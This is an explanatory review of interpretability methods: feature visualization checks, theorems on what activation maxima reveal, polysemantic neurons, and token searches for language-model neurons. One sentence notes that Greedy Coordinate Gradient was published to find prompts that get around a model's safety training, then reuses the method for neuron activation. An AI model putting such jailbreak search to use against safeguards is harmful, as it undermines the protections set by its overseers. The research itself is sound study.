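A score of 1 means that the generated image is processed as much like photographs of its class as those photographs are like one another. A score of 0 means that it is processed no more like them than a photograph of something else is. For example, if r(same) were 0.30, r(different) 0.20 and r(generated) 0.21, the score would be 0.1.

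Comparing all classes in full would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers used ten randomly chosen classes with ten generated images each. They left out photographs that the network misclassified and smoothed the scores over neighboring layers. The similarity score stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of cats had about as little in common with generated images of cats as with photographs of pizza. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The score rose in the last third, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because the search had pushed the last layer toward the class, and two images can reach similar late activations through different earlier ones.

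The low scores in the earliest layers are not very worrying. Photographs of the same class may share little there, and Geirhos and colleagues had to exclude a few layers in which r(same) and r(different) were almost equal. They accept that a good generated image could differ from photographs in low-level features. They object mainly to the low scores in the middle of the network, where images of the same class should have recognizable content in common.

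The researchers used two other collections of photographs to test whether any unfamiliar kind of image would score poorly. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as the original data but is harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both collections, the network still processed photographs of the same class much more alike than it processed photographs and generated images, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result. Generated images might still score poorly because they are much stranger than any photograph, but this would hardly make them better guides to how the network processes photographs.

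A more serious difficulty is that photographs of a class share more than the object. Most photographs of airplanes contain sky, which raises r(same). An image that correctly showed only what the "airplane" unit responds to would leave out the sky and score lower as a result. A misleading image can also score well. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic generated image of a cow on grass would score well but mislead people about what the unit responds to. The score therefore measures similarity to ordinary images, including their accidental regularities, while optimization is partly meant to remove those regularities. Still, missing backgrounds alone seem unlikely to explain a score of almost zero through most of the network.

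The researchers conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images." Their evidence is good for what they tested, which was the class units of one network and one way of generating images. For hidden units, the conclusion is more of a warning. The same test could be run on a hidden unit by replacing the photographs of a class with the dataset images that activate the unit most strongly.

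### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can alter a network can make its generated images unrelated to how its units respond to real images, with little or no change in the network's accuracy. Their theorems imply that a better search could not make the images reliable in general, because even a perfect search finds only the extremes of a unit's behavior.

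Let f(x) be the unit's activation on an image x, with pixel values and activations scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect search would find the images x_max and x_min that produce the highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min. An observer, who may be a person or a program, then has to predict f(x) for every other image from these four items, using any rule. The error of a rule is the largest difference between its prediction and the true activation over all possible images.

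Without any insight, an observer can always predict the midpoint between f_min and f_max, and the error will be at most half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. The first theorem shows that for neural networks no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit f, there is another possible unit f′ with the same four items for which the rule's error is at least half the range. The second theorem shows that the observer can't even reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

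The proof rests on pairs of functions that agree at the extremes and disagree in between. With a single input x between 0 and 1, one such pair is

f₁(x) = 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The first function stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1 (a very slight slope on the flat parts would make these the only extremes). The observer has the same information about both, so must predict the same value at x = 0.5, where the first function is 0 and the second is 1. That prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

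These functions need only one or two neurons, and a sufficiently large ReLU network can represent any continuous function made of straight pieces. So whatever extremes a search finds, other networks share them and behave quite differently elsewhere. Knowing that the network was trained to minimize its average error doesn't help, because for each function in the pair, some dataset would make such training lead to exactly that function.

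To do better, the observer has to know something about the function beforehand. Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much is enough:

| What the observer knows about f | Can the observer predict f(x), exactly or approximately? | Can the observer tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| f is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
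| f consists of straight pieces, or never changes direction | No | No |
| f is convex (it only curves upward) | No | No |
| f changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| f is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| f is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| f is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that accurate prediction isn't guaranteed, though some predictions may still be right. Convexity may reduce the unavoidable error from a half to a quarter of the range. A limit on the rate of change helps only if it leaves the function little freedom. For example, if f must rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and its slope can't exceed 1, it must be a straight line. If the slope can reach 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible again.

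When each pixel is limited separately, an observer can't always work out even a weighted sum from the images that minimize and maximize it. For example, 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ and 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ both rise from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) the first is 0.1 and the second is 0.9. If we instead limit the total length of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image for a weighted sum is a scaled copy of the weights, and the observer can work out the whole function from it. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could help in a similar way for functions this simple. The benefit doesn't carry over to deep units, which are more complicated.

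The theorems are about the worst case, and it isn't clear how much they tell us about the networks people actually train. An observer can still predict a particular unit well, but the same rule would then fail on some other possible unit with the same extremes, and Geirhos and colleagues know of no way to tell the two apart beforehand. But researchers usually have more information than four items, since they can look at dataset examples and often know what data the network learned from. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that training on photographs tends to produce units that people predict correctly. They add that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so one can't dismiss them as oddities that training would never produce.

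Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualization useful for exploring what a network represents, but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They recommend always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. They see a way forward both in methods that depart radically from maximizing activation and in networks whose structure makes their units easier to predict.

### Can people predict the unit's response?

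The main experiments on whether generated images help people understand real networks date from 2020 to 2023 and used the 2017 techniques. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants two photographs, one that strongly activated a channel of Inception-V1 and one that activated it very little, and asked them to pick the first. As a guide, participants saw reference images for the channel, either generated ones or dataset examples. Guessing would be right half the time.

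In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with generated images and 92% with dataset examples. Without reference images they were close to chance, so the generated images clearly helped, but less than the dataset examples, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. People were also more confident with dataset examples and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger difference, 72% with generated images against 91% with dataset examples. These scores dropped to about 65% and 73% when people saw only one strongly activating image instead of nine strong and nine weak ones. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. People did only slightly better on channels picked for their clear images than on random ones, and this difference could have been due to chance.

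One objection is that dataset examples had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how networks behave on natural inputs. This is a good answer for questions about ordinary behavior, but the experiment does not test every use of generated images. For example, it tests nothing like the case in which Nguyen and colleagues saw branches in generated images and suspected that a captioning model was inferring birds from branches.

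That example suggests a stricter comparison. If optimization really separates causes from mere correlates, generated images should help people predict what happens when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers themselves. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. In one copy the patch was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. The scores were:

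| Reference images | Correct answers by crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Generated images | 67% |
| Dataset examples, a mixture of both, or dataset examples blurred outside the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Generated images helped, but no more than the alternatives, and the mixture was no better than either kind alone. The advice to look at both may still hold for other tasks, but these results give no evidence that the two kinds complement each other in this one. The 67% is also only slightly higher than the score of about 63% that someone would have got by ignoring the channel and always choosing the copy in which the main object was uncovered. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the two researchers did only 1–6 percentage points better than the crowdworkers. The task itself may be part of the difficulty, because a square of fixed size can't always cover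 exactly what a channel responds to. Scores also varied a lot from channel to channel. One channel that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern was easy, while for many others people did little better than chance.

Both experiments used Inception-V1, a 2014 network on which the 2017 techniques had mostly been refined. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first kind of task with nine models, 767 units and more than 1,900 crowdworkers, who gave over 130,000 answers. The models ranged from Inception-V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For a fair comparison, the researchers adjusted the search so that generated images activated units to a comparable degree in different models. They did not generate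 images for vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

Dataset examples were more helpful than generated images in every model tested with both. People answered correctly about 80% of the time with dataset examples, and neither larger models nor larger datasets improved on this. Generated images worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, which fits the idea that fine noise is part of the problem, but dataset examples were still far better. Among the other models, generated images seemed to become less helpful as classification accuracy rose. These comparisons tested people on the most and least activating images available. On a harder version of the task, people's scores dropped sharply, even with dataset examples. Recognizing the images that activate a unit most is therefore much easier than predicting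 its response to an arbitrary image.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the results of the path-similarity test may explain why generated images helped people less. They also used the 2023 answers to test their theory's prediction that people should find units easier to interpret if the units behave more like a weighted sum. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so the researchers started the search from photographs that strongly activated each of 84 Inception-V1 units and measured how much the gradient turned from step to step. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps had higher human scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relationship was weaker over the whole search, and a second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores. The researchers call this evidence very preliminary.

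Newer techniques such as MACO may give better results, but Fel and colleagues compared MACO images only with other generated images and with no images, so it is still unclear whether MACO images are more useful than dataset examples. Zimmermann and colleagues released their participants' answers as a dataset for developing automated measures of interpretability, to make such comparisons cheaper. An automated measure could cover every unit in a network, whereas the 2023 experiment needed about 30 people for each unit.

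### A checklist

These checks are listed roughly in order of cost. The first three need little more than running the network again.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Record the unit's activation, after the nonlinearity, on a large set of real images and on the generated image | The unit is always at zero on real images, or the generated image activates it several times more than any real image |
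| Repeat the search from different starting images and with different settings, and keep every result | The images show different things, or the recognizable ones are not among the strongest |
| Look at which other units the generated image activates | It activates another unit of the same kind more than the intended one |
| Compare activations in earlier layers with those for real images that activate the unit | The normalized similarity is near zero in the middle layers |
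| Use the image to predict the unit's response to new photographs, including moderately activating ones and ones with parts covered | Predictions are no better than with dataset examples, or no better than with no reference images |

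## Testing an image-model unit for more than one meaning

A generated image can pass all of these checks and still show only part of what a unit responds to, because activation maximization searches for a single best input. If a unit responds strongly to cats and slightly less to cars, the search may return only a cat, or a blend of the two that nobody recognizes as either.

### How one image can hide a second meaning

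Let A and B be the strengths of two unrelated concepts in an image. The concepts are orthogonal, so either strength can change without affecting the other. Neither strength can be negative, and the input (A, B) has a length of at most 1. Suppose that a unit computes

a = A + 0.8B

Concept A alone gives an activation of 1, and concept B alone gives 0.8. As with any weighted sum, the best input points along the weights, so it is (1, 0.8)/√1.64, or about (0.78, 0.62), and gives an activation of 1.28. If A is a cat and B is a car, this input looks something like a cat with headlights. Real photographs may never contain such a hybrid, in which case none activates the unit above 1. A person who sees only the hybrid could easily mistake it for one concept instead of two.

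Now suppose that the unit computes

a = max(A, 0.8B)

It gives the same activations as before for A alone and B alone, but the hybrid now gives only 0.78, so mixing the concepts no longer helps. The best input is (1, 0), a plain cat, and nothing in the image suggests that the unit also responds to cars.

Repeating the search from different starting points may or may not reveal the cars. The gradient of the second unit is (1, 0) where A is greater than 0.8B and (0, 0.8) where it is smaller, so a search that starts in the second region ends at (0, 1). If the starting points are spread evenly over the directions between the two axes, about 57% of searches end at the cat and 43% at the car. A few repetitions would then be enough, as long as the researcher keeps the car despite its lower activation. But Nguyen and colleagues report that in real networks, searches from different random images often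 converge to similar results, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a unit has only one meaning.

### Several images that have to differ

A more direct test is to optimize several images together and add a term that rewards differences between them. For images x₁, x₂ and so on, the search maximizes

Σ a(x_k) + λC

where C is the diversity term and λ determines how much it counts. Olah and colleagues took theirs from research on artistic style transfer. They first describe each image by the channels that are active together in some layer. If h_i(p) is the activation of channel i at position p, the entry for channels i and j is

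G(i, j) = Σ h_i(p) × h_j(p), summed over all positions p

The table of these entries is the image's Gram matrix. Writing the matrix for image k as one long list g_k, the diversity term is

C = −Σ (g_k · g_m) / (|g_k| |g_m|), summed over all k and m with m ≠ k

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if their entries are in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Because the Gram matrix sums over positions, two images that differ only in where an object appears count as almost the same.

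We can try this on the small units by optimizing two images and using each image's strengths (A, B) in place of the Gram matrices. Each pair counts twice in the sum, so with λ = 0.15 the penalty for two identical images is 0.3. For the unit max(A, 0.8B), two cats give 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and a cat and a car give 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the best pair is a cat and a car. For the unit A + 0.8B, the best pair with the same λ is still two copies of the hybrid, which give 2.26, compared with 1.8 for a cat and a car.

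A larger λ can make a unit appear to have a second meaning when it doesn't. If a unit responds only to cats, with a = A, and λ is 0.6, two cats give 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, but a cat and a car give 1, so the search returns a car. The activation of each image distinguishes the two cases, since the car's is 0.8 for the unit that responds to cars and 0 for the one that doesn't. Researchers who show a set of diverse images should therefore report the activation for each. There is no established rule for choosing λ. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how different two images should be and how to measure their similarity.

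In *Feature Visualization*, the diversity term corrected some misleading impressions from single images. The unit whose single image looked like the top of a dog's head also produced images without eyes and one with upward curves, so the researchers concluded that it responded mainly to fur. A unit in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1 produced four different curved patterns, and one in layer mixed5a produced several types of balls. But Olah and colleagues also saw the term introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and divide things up unnaturally. The ball images, for example, did not clearly separate soccer balls from tennis balls.

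The ball unit also shows why different images don't necessarily mean different concepts. Researchers call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several distinct types of input. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face unit that responded to both human and lion faces. The facets may belong to one concept or to several. A diversity term can bring out facets, but a person still has to decide whether they have anything in common.

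### Starting points and clusters

Another way to find a second meaning is to start the search near it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that groups the training images, averages each group, and starts one search from each average. For the unit max(A, 0.8B), a search that starts from a car ends at a car. For A + 0.8B, every search ends at the hybrid, so varying the starting image would not show that the hybrid has two parts.

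According to Olah and colleagues, this approach had limited success. One danger is that a search starting from a real photograph can greatly raise the activation by adding a pattern too faint to see. The result still looks like the photograph, even if the unit never responded to anything visible in it. It therefore helps to record the activation at the start as well as at the end. If the photograph of a car initially produced an activation near zero, a high final activation is no reason to think that the unit responds to cars.

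Nguyen and colleagues list several other ways to get variety. Researchers have added noise at every step, blocked some of the network's paths when computing the gradient, and maximized a second unit along with the first. For example, maximizing a bird unit together with an apron unit gave one picture of a bird, and maximizing it with a candle unit gave a quite different one. Using a generator network is not enough by itself to produce variety. An early generator method produced realistic images, but they resembled the nine real images that activated the unit most, so they revealed little new.

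Researchers can also look for groups among the dataset examples. In 2015 work described by Olah and colleagues, Wei and others recorded a network's activations over the whole training set, clustered them, and generated an image for the center of each cluster. They wanted to see the different facets of a class, but researchers can do the same for a hidden unit by clustering only the images that activate it. Olah and colleagues thought clustering could separate facets more naturally than a diversity term, though it might be less helpful for understanding how the network behaves on other data.

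Clustering can show that a unit responds to different kinds of images, but not that it responds to them for different reasons. The number of clusters can exceed the number of meanings, because an algorithm set to find two groups will find two even for a unit that responds only to dogs, perhaps long-haired and short-haired ones. The result also depends on which layer's activations are clustered. Early activations tend to group images by color and texture, and late activations by class. In a late layer, photographs of cats and cars will be far apart even if the unit responds to a shape that both contain.

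### Looking below the strongest examples

A common practice is to look at the nine images that activate a unit most, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that these may represent only one of several types. Suppose that a collection contains 1,000 photographs of cats, with A spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1,000 photographs of cars, with B spread in the same way. No photograph contains both. For either of the units above, the photographs divide as follows:

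| Activation | Photographs of cats | Photographs of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 400 | 500 |
| Below 0.4 | 400 | 500 |

The top nine photographs all show cats, and so do the top 200, but most of the photographs with an activation between 0.4 and 0.8 show cars. Someone who looked only at the top photographs would call it a cat unit. A simple way to avoid this mistake is to divide the range of activations into bands and look at a random sample from each.

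It is harder to decide which responses are too weak to count. Many units respond weakly to many different images, so if every weak response counts, almost no unit has a single meaning. A unit's value can also be well below zero before the ReLU is applied, and the images that lower it most may help explain what raises it.

### Units with no obvious single meaning

The results of these tests vary from unit to unit. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues write in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) that single neurons often represent individual, meaningful features, but that many represent several unrelated ones. The best-known of these polysemantic neurons is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1. When Olah and colleagues applied the diversity term to it in 2017, they produced images of cats, foxes and cars, and took this as a sign that neurons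 might not be the right units for understanding a network.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 report in the Chinese technology press, gives the number 4e:55 for the neuron for cat faces and car fronts in *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah, Cammarata and others. The two famous examples, often mentioned as separate cases, are therefore the same unit, and a mistake about one would also apply to the other.

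There are plenty of other examples, however. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points to OpenAI Microscope, a public website of visualizations where many neurons in vision models respond to unrelated groups of images, such as "poetry" and "dice". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes three neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50. The table lists these neurons with two units of InceptionV1.

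| Unit | What activates it | Possible single description |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1, mixed5a, unit 9 | Balls of different types | Ball |
| InceptionV1, mixed4e, unit 55 | Faces of cats and foxes, bodies of cars | Disputed, perhaps a V shape |
| ResNet-50, unit 1929 | Lipstick, wild boars | None obvious |
| ResNet-50, unit 1506 | Clock faces, combination locks, tall ground-walking birds | "Dial" covers the clocks and locks but not the birds |
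| ResNet-50, unit 696 | Hedge mazes, toy-sized terriers | None obvious |

Unit 1506 has three meanings if we count each kind of object separately, and two if we group the dials together. A list of objects can't rule out a shape or texture that clock faces share with tall birds, so calling a unit polysemantic is always somewhat provisional. Saying it has a single meaning is provisional too, because with enough ingenuity one can find something in common between almost any two groups of pictures. We can choose between the two interpretations by testing whether the unit responds as predicted to images that contain only the supposed common property.

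Inputs that look very different sometimes belong together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. They found neurons that responded to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. A test based on visual similarity would put a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" in different clusters, but a unit that responds to both has one meaning in the ordinary sense. *clip enrichment circuits*, a follow-up project on a smaller version of CLIP, examined individual units in the last layer of the model's image half, together with their connections.

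### Neurons compared with random directions

Even a unit whose images all fit one description may not be special. A neuron is only one direction in the space of a layer's activations, and other directions can also produce coherent images. To test this, researchers choose a list v of random weights and score each image by v · h, where h is the list of the layer's activations. For a neuron, v has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. They then look at the highest-scoring images, or generate one by gradient ascent, as they would for a neuron. If the images for random directions look as meaningful as those for neurons, the coherence of a neuron's images is no evidence that the network uses the neuron as a unit of meaning.

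Early studies disagreed about whether neurons are more meaningful than random directions. As Olah and colleagues relate, Szegedy and others found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons, while Bau, Zhou and others found in *Network Dissection* (2017) that neurons were interpretable more often. Olah and colleagues considered their own experience broadly consistent with both results, because random directions often seemed interpretable to them, but less often than neurons. They published images of some random directions that looked meaningful, but they had picked these by hand, so the images don't show how common such directions are.

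The two results are easier to reconcile because a direction's strongest examples can hide the other concepts it responds to. Suppose a layer has three neurons, each responding to one concept, and every photograph contains one of the concepts at a strength c between 0 and 1. The direction v = (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) has length 1 and is about as mixed as a direction can be. Photographs of the third concept score 0.64c, and no photograph of the other two can score above 0.60. Every photograph of the third concept with a strength above 0.94 therefore ranks above all photographs of the others. If there are at least nine of these, the top nine all show the third concept, and the direction looks like a detector for it.

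A coherent set of top images is thus a weak test, since many random directions may pass it without corresponding to anything the network uses as a unit. Neurons may still pass it more often, or do better on a stricter test. The 2017 finding is more informative than the other early finding about whether neurons are special, because it compares how often each kind of direction is interpretable. It fits the expectation that the nonlinearity encourages features to line up with the neuron axes. But even if neurons are interpretable more often than random directions, many could still respond to a mix of features.

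Random directions are also a weak comparison, because nobody chose them for their meaning. Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and got a direction that produced a black-and-white mosaic. Directions like this one, or those learned by a sparse autoencoder, are a stronger comparison. Random directions are still useful as a minimum standard, and Tigges and colleagues include them as a baseline in their 2026 study of language models.

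### A new reading of unit 4e:55

On 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Cammarata published an essay that disputes much of this evidence, including the example he had helped to make famous. He is now a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire. According to Leiphone, he concludes that unit 4e:55 detects V shapes, not cats or cars. Pointed fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its value.

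Leiphone describes two changes in method behind this conclusion. Cammarata's team adjusted the regularization so that the generated image had to activate the network along paths that real images also use. They also studied the images that most suppress the unit, not just those that excite it. According to Cammarata, the older generated images were misleading because the training data contained so many cats and dogs. The search could raise the activation by adding whiskers and fur, which researchers then took to be the unit's meaning.

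A third unit might compute a = V, where V is the strength of a V shape. If V is 1 in a typical cat face and 0.8 in a typical car front, this unit gives 1 for cats and 0.8 for cars, just as the other two units do. Ranking these images can't distinguish the three units, so the evidence has to come from other images. A flame with a V strength of 0.9 should give 0.9 if the unit responds to V shapes and 0 if it responds only to cats and cars. A cat whose face shows no V should give 0 in the first case and a high activation in the second.

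The flames and the jets of water are therefore good evidence for a shared shape, and better evidence than more cats and cars would have been. But they don't show that "V shape" fully describes what the unit responds to. Because the description is so broad, it should also be tested on V shapes that weren't selected for high activation, such as roofs and open books. If many of these leave the unit inactive, the V is only part of what it responds to. Even if the new reading is right, it explains only this unit, and the responses to lipstick and wild boars would need a separate explanation.

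### Retraining InceptionV1

Cammarata bases his broader claim about image networks on retraining InceptionV1. When he and others first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now blames problems in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made those layers look even worse. He applied changes like those designed to help deep layers learn in later networks, without altering InceptionV1's size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of last-layer neurons became "easily interpretable".

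The figure appears to be Cammarata's own judgment, since he names no independent raters and gives no scoring rule with it. He has put the network online, so others can browse it and disagree with him about particular neurons. He calls the essay informal and "a working hypothesis".

Leiphone explains that a network is "clean" in Cammarata's sense if it has a coherent organization that people can read, even when a neuron does several things. For example, a neuron might respond first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then extend to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call this neuron polysemantic, but Cammarata would call it understandable because each extension follows from an earlier one. A researcher could accept all of his observations and still count many neurons as polysemantic.

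Both the network and the tools have changed since the old figure, so part of the rise from almost none to almost all could come from better images of the same neurons. Leiphone reports that the original InceptionV1 looks considerably more interpretable with the new tools. But Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and found that its deep layers were still messy. This comparison is more informative because he examined both versions in the same work, and it suggests that the architecture does make a difference.

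In the 2023 experiment by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, people were no better at predicting the activations of units in larger and newer models, which suggests the opposite. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a neuron's images may make sense to an expert while other people still predict its activation poorly. The obvious next step would be to give people the same prediction task for the original and the improved InceptionV1, with random directions as a control.

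Other researchers have objected to the essay as a whole. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, which is a fair worry about a figure with no stated criterion. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Even if every neuron in a network had a clear label, the network could still be mostly unexplained in Hilton's sense, because the labels wouldn't show how the neurons work together.

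Cammarata also trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Superposition would instead lead us to expect a network short of neurons to store unrelated things together. Cammarata's essay also disputes the circuit that *Zoom In* had presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons.

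Leiphone describes an even harsher test on an early layer called 3b. InceptionV1 has no residual stream to carry information around this layer, so everything has to pass through it. Cammarata reduced the layer from 480 neurons to 10, retrained the network from scratch, and found all ten neurons interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten previous neurons that had each detected curves at a different angle. Two others responded to circles and together covered several kinds that had previously been separate.

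This is evidence that a severe shortage of neurons needn't lead to arbitrary mixtures, at least in a layer that deals with simple shapes. Curves at different angles are closely related, so a network can merge them without combining concepts as dissimilar as lipstick and wild boars. Making the same reduction in a late layer, where the concepts have less in common, would be a stronger test.

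## Finding the text that excites a language-model neuron and counting its meanings

We can ask what excites a language-model neuron and whether it responds to one thing or several, just as we can for a channel in an image network. But we have to search for the answer differently. Gradient ascent improves an image through thousands of tiny changes to its pixels, whereas text can't be changed in tiny steps because there is no gradual series of words between "cat" and "car".

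### Why gradient ascent doesn't produce text

A language model represents each token as an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers just as it adjusts pixels, but the result almost never matches the embedding of a real token.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried this with BERT, a language model from 2018. They sampled 924 units, which were entries in the output of BERT's MLP blocks rather than MLP neurons, and optimized a one-token input vector for each. The optimized vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. When the researchers tried every token in BERT's vocabulary instead, the best token for each unit produced an average of only 1.28. The optimized vectors were not close to any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest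 one. For comparison, the similarity is 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For 99.7% of the units, the nearest word was not the one that activated the unit most, so rounding the vector to a real token would usually give the wrong answer.

Baeumel and colleagues point out that real words activate a unit to only about 3% of its potential, and they doubt that words can faithfully describe what the unit does. This is debatable, because BERT never receives the vectors that would activate the unit more strongly. Those vectors resemble the fine patterns that excite an image unit but hardly occur in photographs, and the researchers used no regularizer to discourage them. Their result for groups of units is more informative. When they optimized one input vector to excite 250 to 450 units that a word activates strongly, the vector seemed to end up close in meaning to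 real words. We would expect this if BERT represents words across many units, but hundreds of targets also constrain the vector much more tightly than one does.

### Searching over tokens

Many current methods use only real tokens and rely on the gradient just to guess which replacements might help. The basic version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and others published in 2023 as a way to find prompts that get around a model's safety training. For a neuron with activation a, it works as follows:

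1. Start from any prompt.
2. For each position in the prompt and each token b in the vocabulary, estimate how much the activation would change if b replaced the current token c. The estimate is (e(b) − e(c)) · ∂a/∂e, where e(b) and e(c) are the embeddings and ∂a/∂e is the gradient at that position.
3. Keep the few hundred tokens with the highest estimates for each position.
4. Make a few dozen copies of the prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a random choice from these lists.
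5. Run the model on every copy, keep the one with the highest activation, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is needed because a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. Suppose embeddings are single numbers and the activation on a one-token prompt is e × (4 − e), where e is the token's embedding. The vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings 0, 1 and 4. The gradient at the first token is 4, so the estimated gains from switching are 4 for the second token and 16 for the third. The true gains are 3 and 0. The search finds the better token only because it tries both. Ordinary gradient ascent would end at an embedding of 2, which doesn't correspond to any token.

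The estimates are also poor in practice. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested GCG on features of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among the 1,024 tokens with the highest estimates at a position, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the ranking, though the largest gains were more common near the top. GCG runs that started from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation in a dataset. Their method, ADAPT, starts from text that the model considers likely, develops several groups of prompts separately, and alternates between gradient-based replacements and tokens that the model predicts. It reached a higher activation than GCG for 70% of 486 features.

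With no other constraint, this kind of search usually produces gibberish, a mixture of word fragments, punctuation and different scripts. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty for unlikely text. For a prompt t of n tokens, their method maximizes

a(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(i)

where H(i) is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to token i after the tokens before it. The best λ varies from neuron to neuron, so the method develops eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. The user can then choose between fluent prompts that activate the neuron moderately and garbled ones that activate it strongly.

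It is unclear how much fluency helps people understand the neuron. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters judge how well prompts for 60 autoencoder features revealed each feature's known pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference, while prompts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret (a correlation of 0.65). A garbled prompt can evidently be useful if it contains the right words. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, still tests for both strong activation and fluent text, and its researchers use other language models to improve the wording.

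Thompson and colleagues closely studied neuron 5 of layer 10 in Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example" and "i.e.", and to the Spanish word "ejemplo". The search also found that the misspelling "exmaple" excites it, and that "i.e. for example" excites it more than either phrase alone. A corpus would rarely contain such combinations, and they suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. However, the highest activation in each of 60 runs varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the neuron's main meaning.

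### Searching a corpus for both signs

Running the model on a large collection of text is still the usual method, in large part because it takes less compute. One pass through the collection provides examples for every neuron, whereas optimization has to be run separately for each. A run of the kind Cardoso and colleagues used takes about 80 seconds on one GPU. At that speed, searching for both positive and negative activations of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take one GPU more than two years, even without allowing for the model's larger size.

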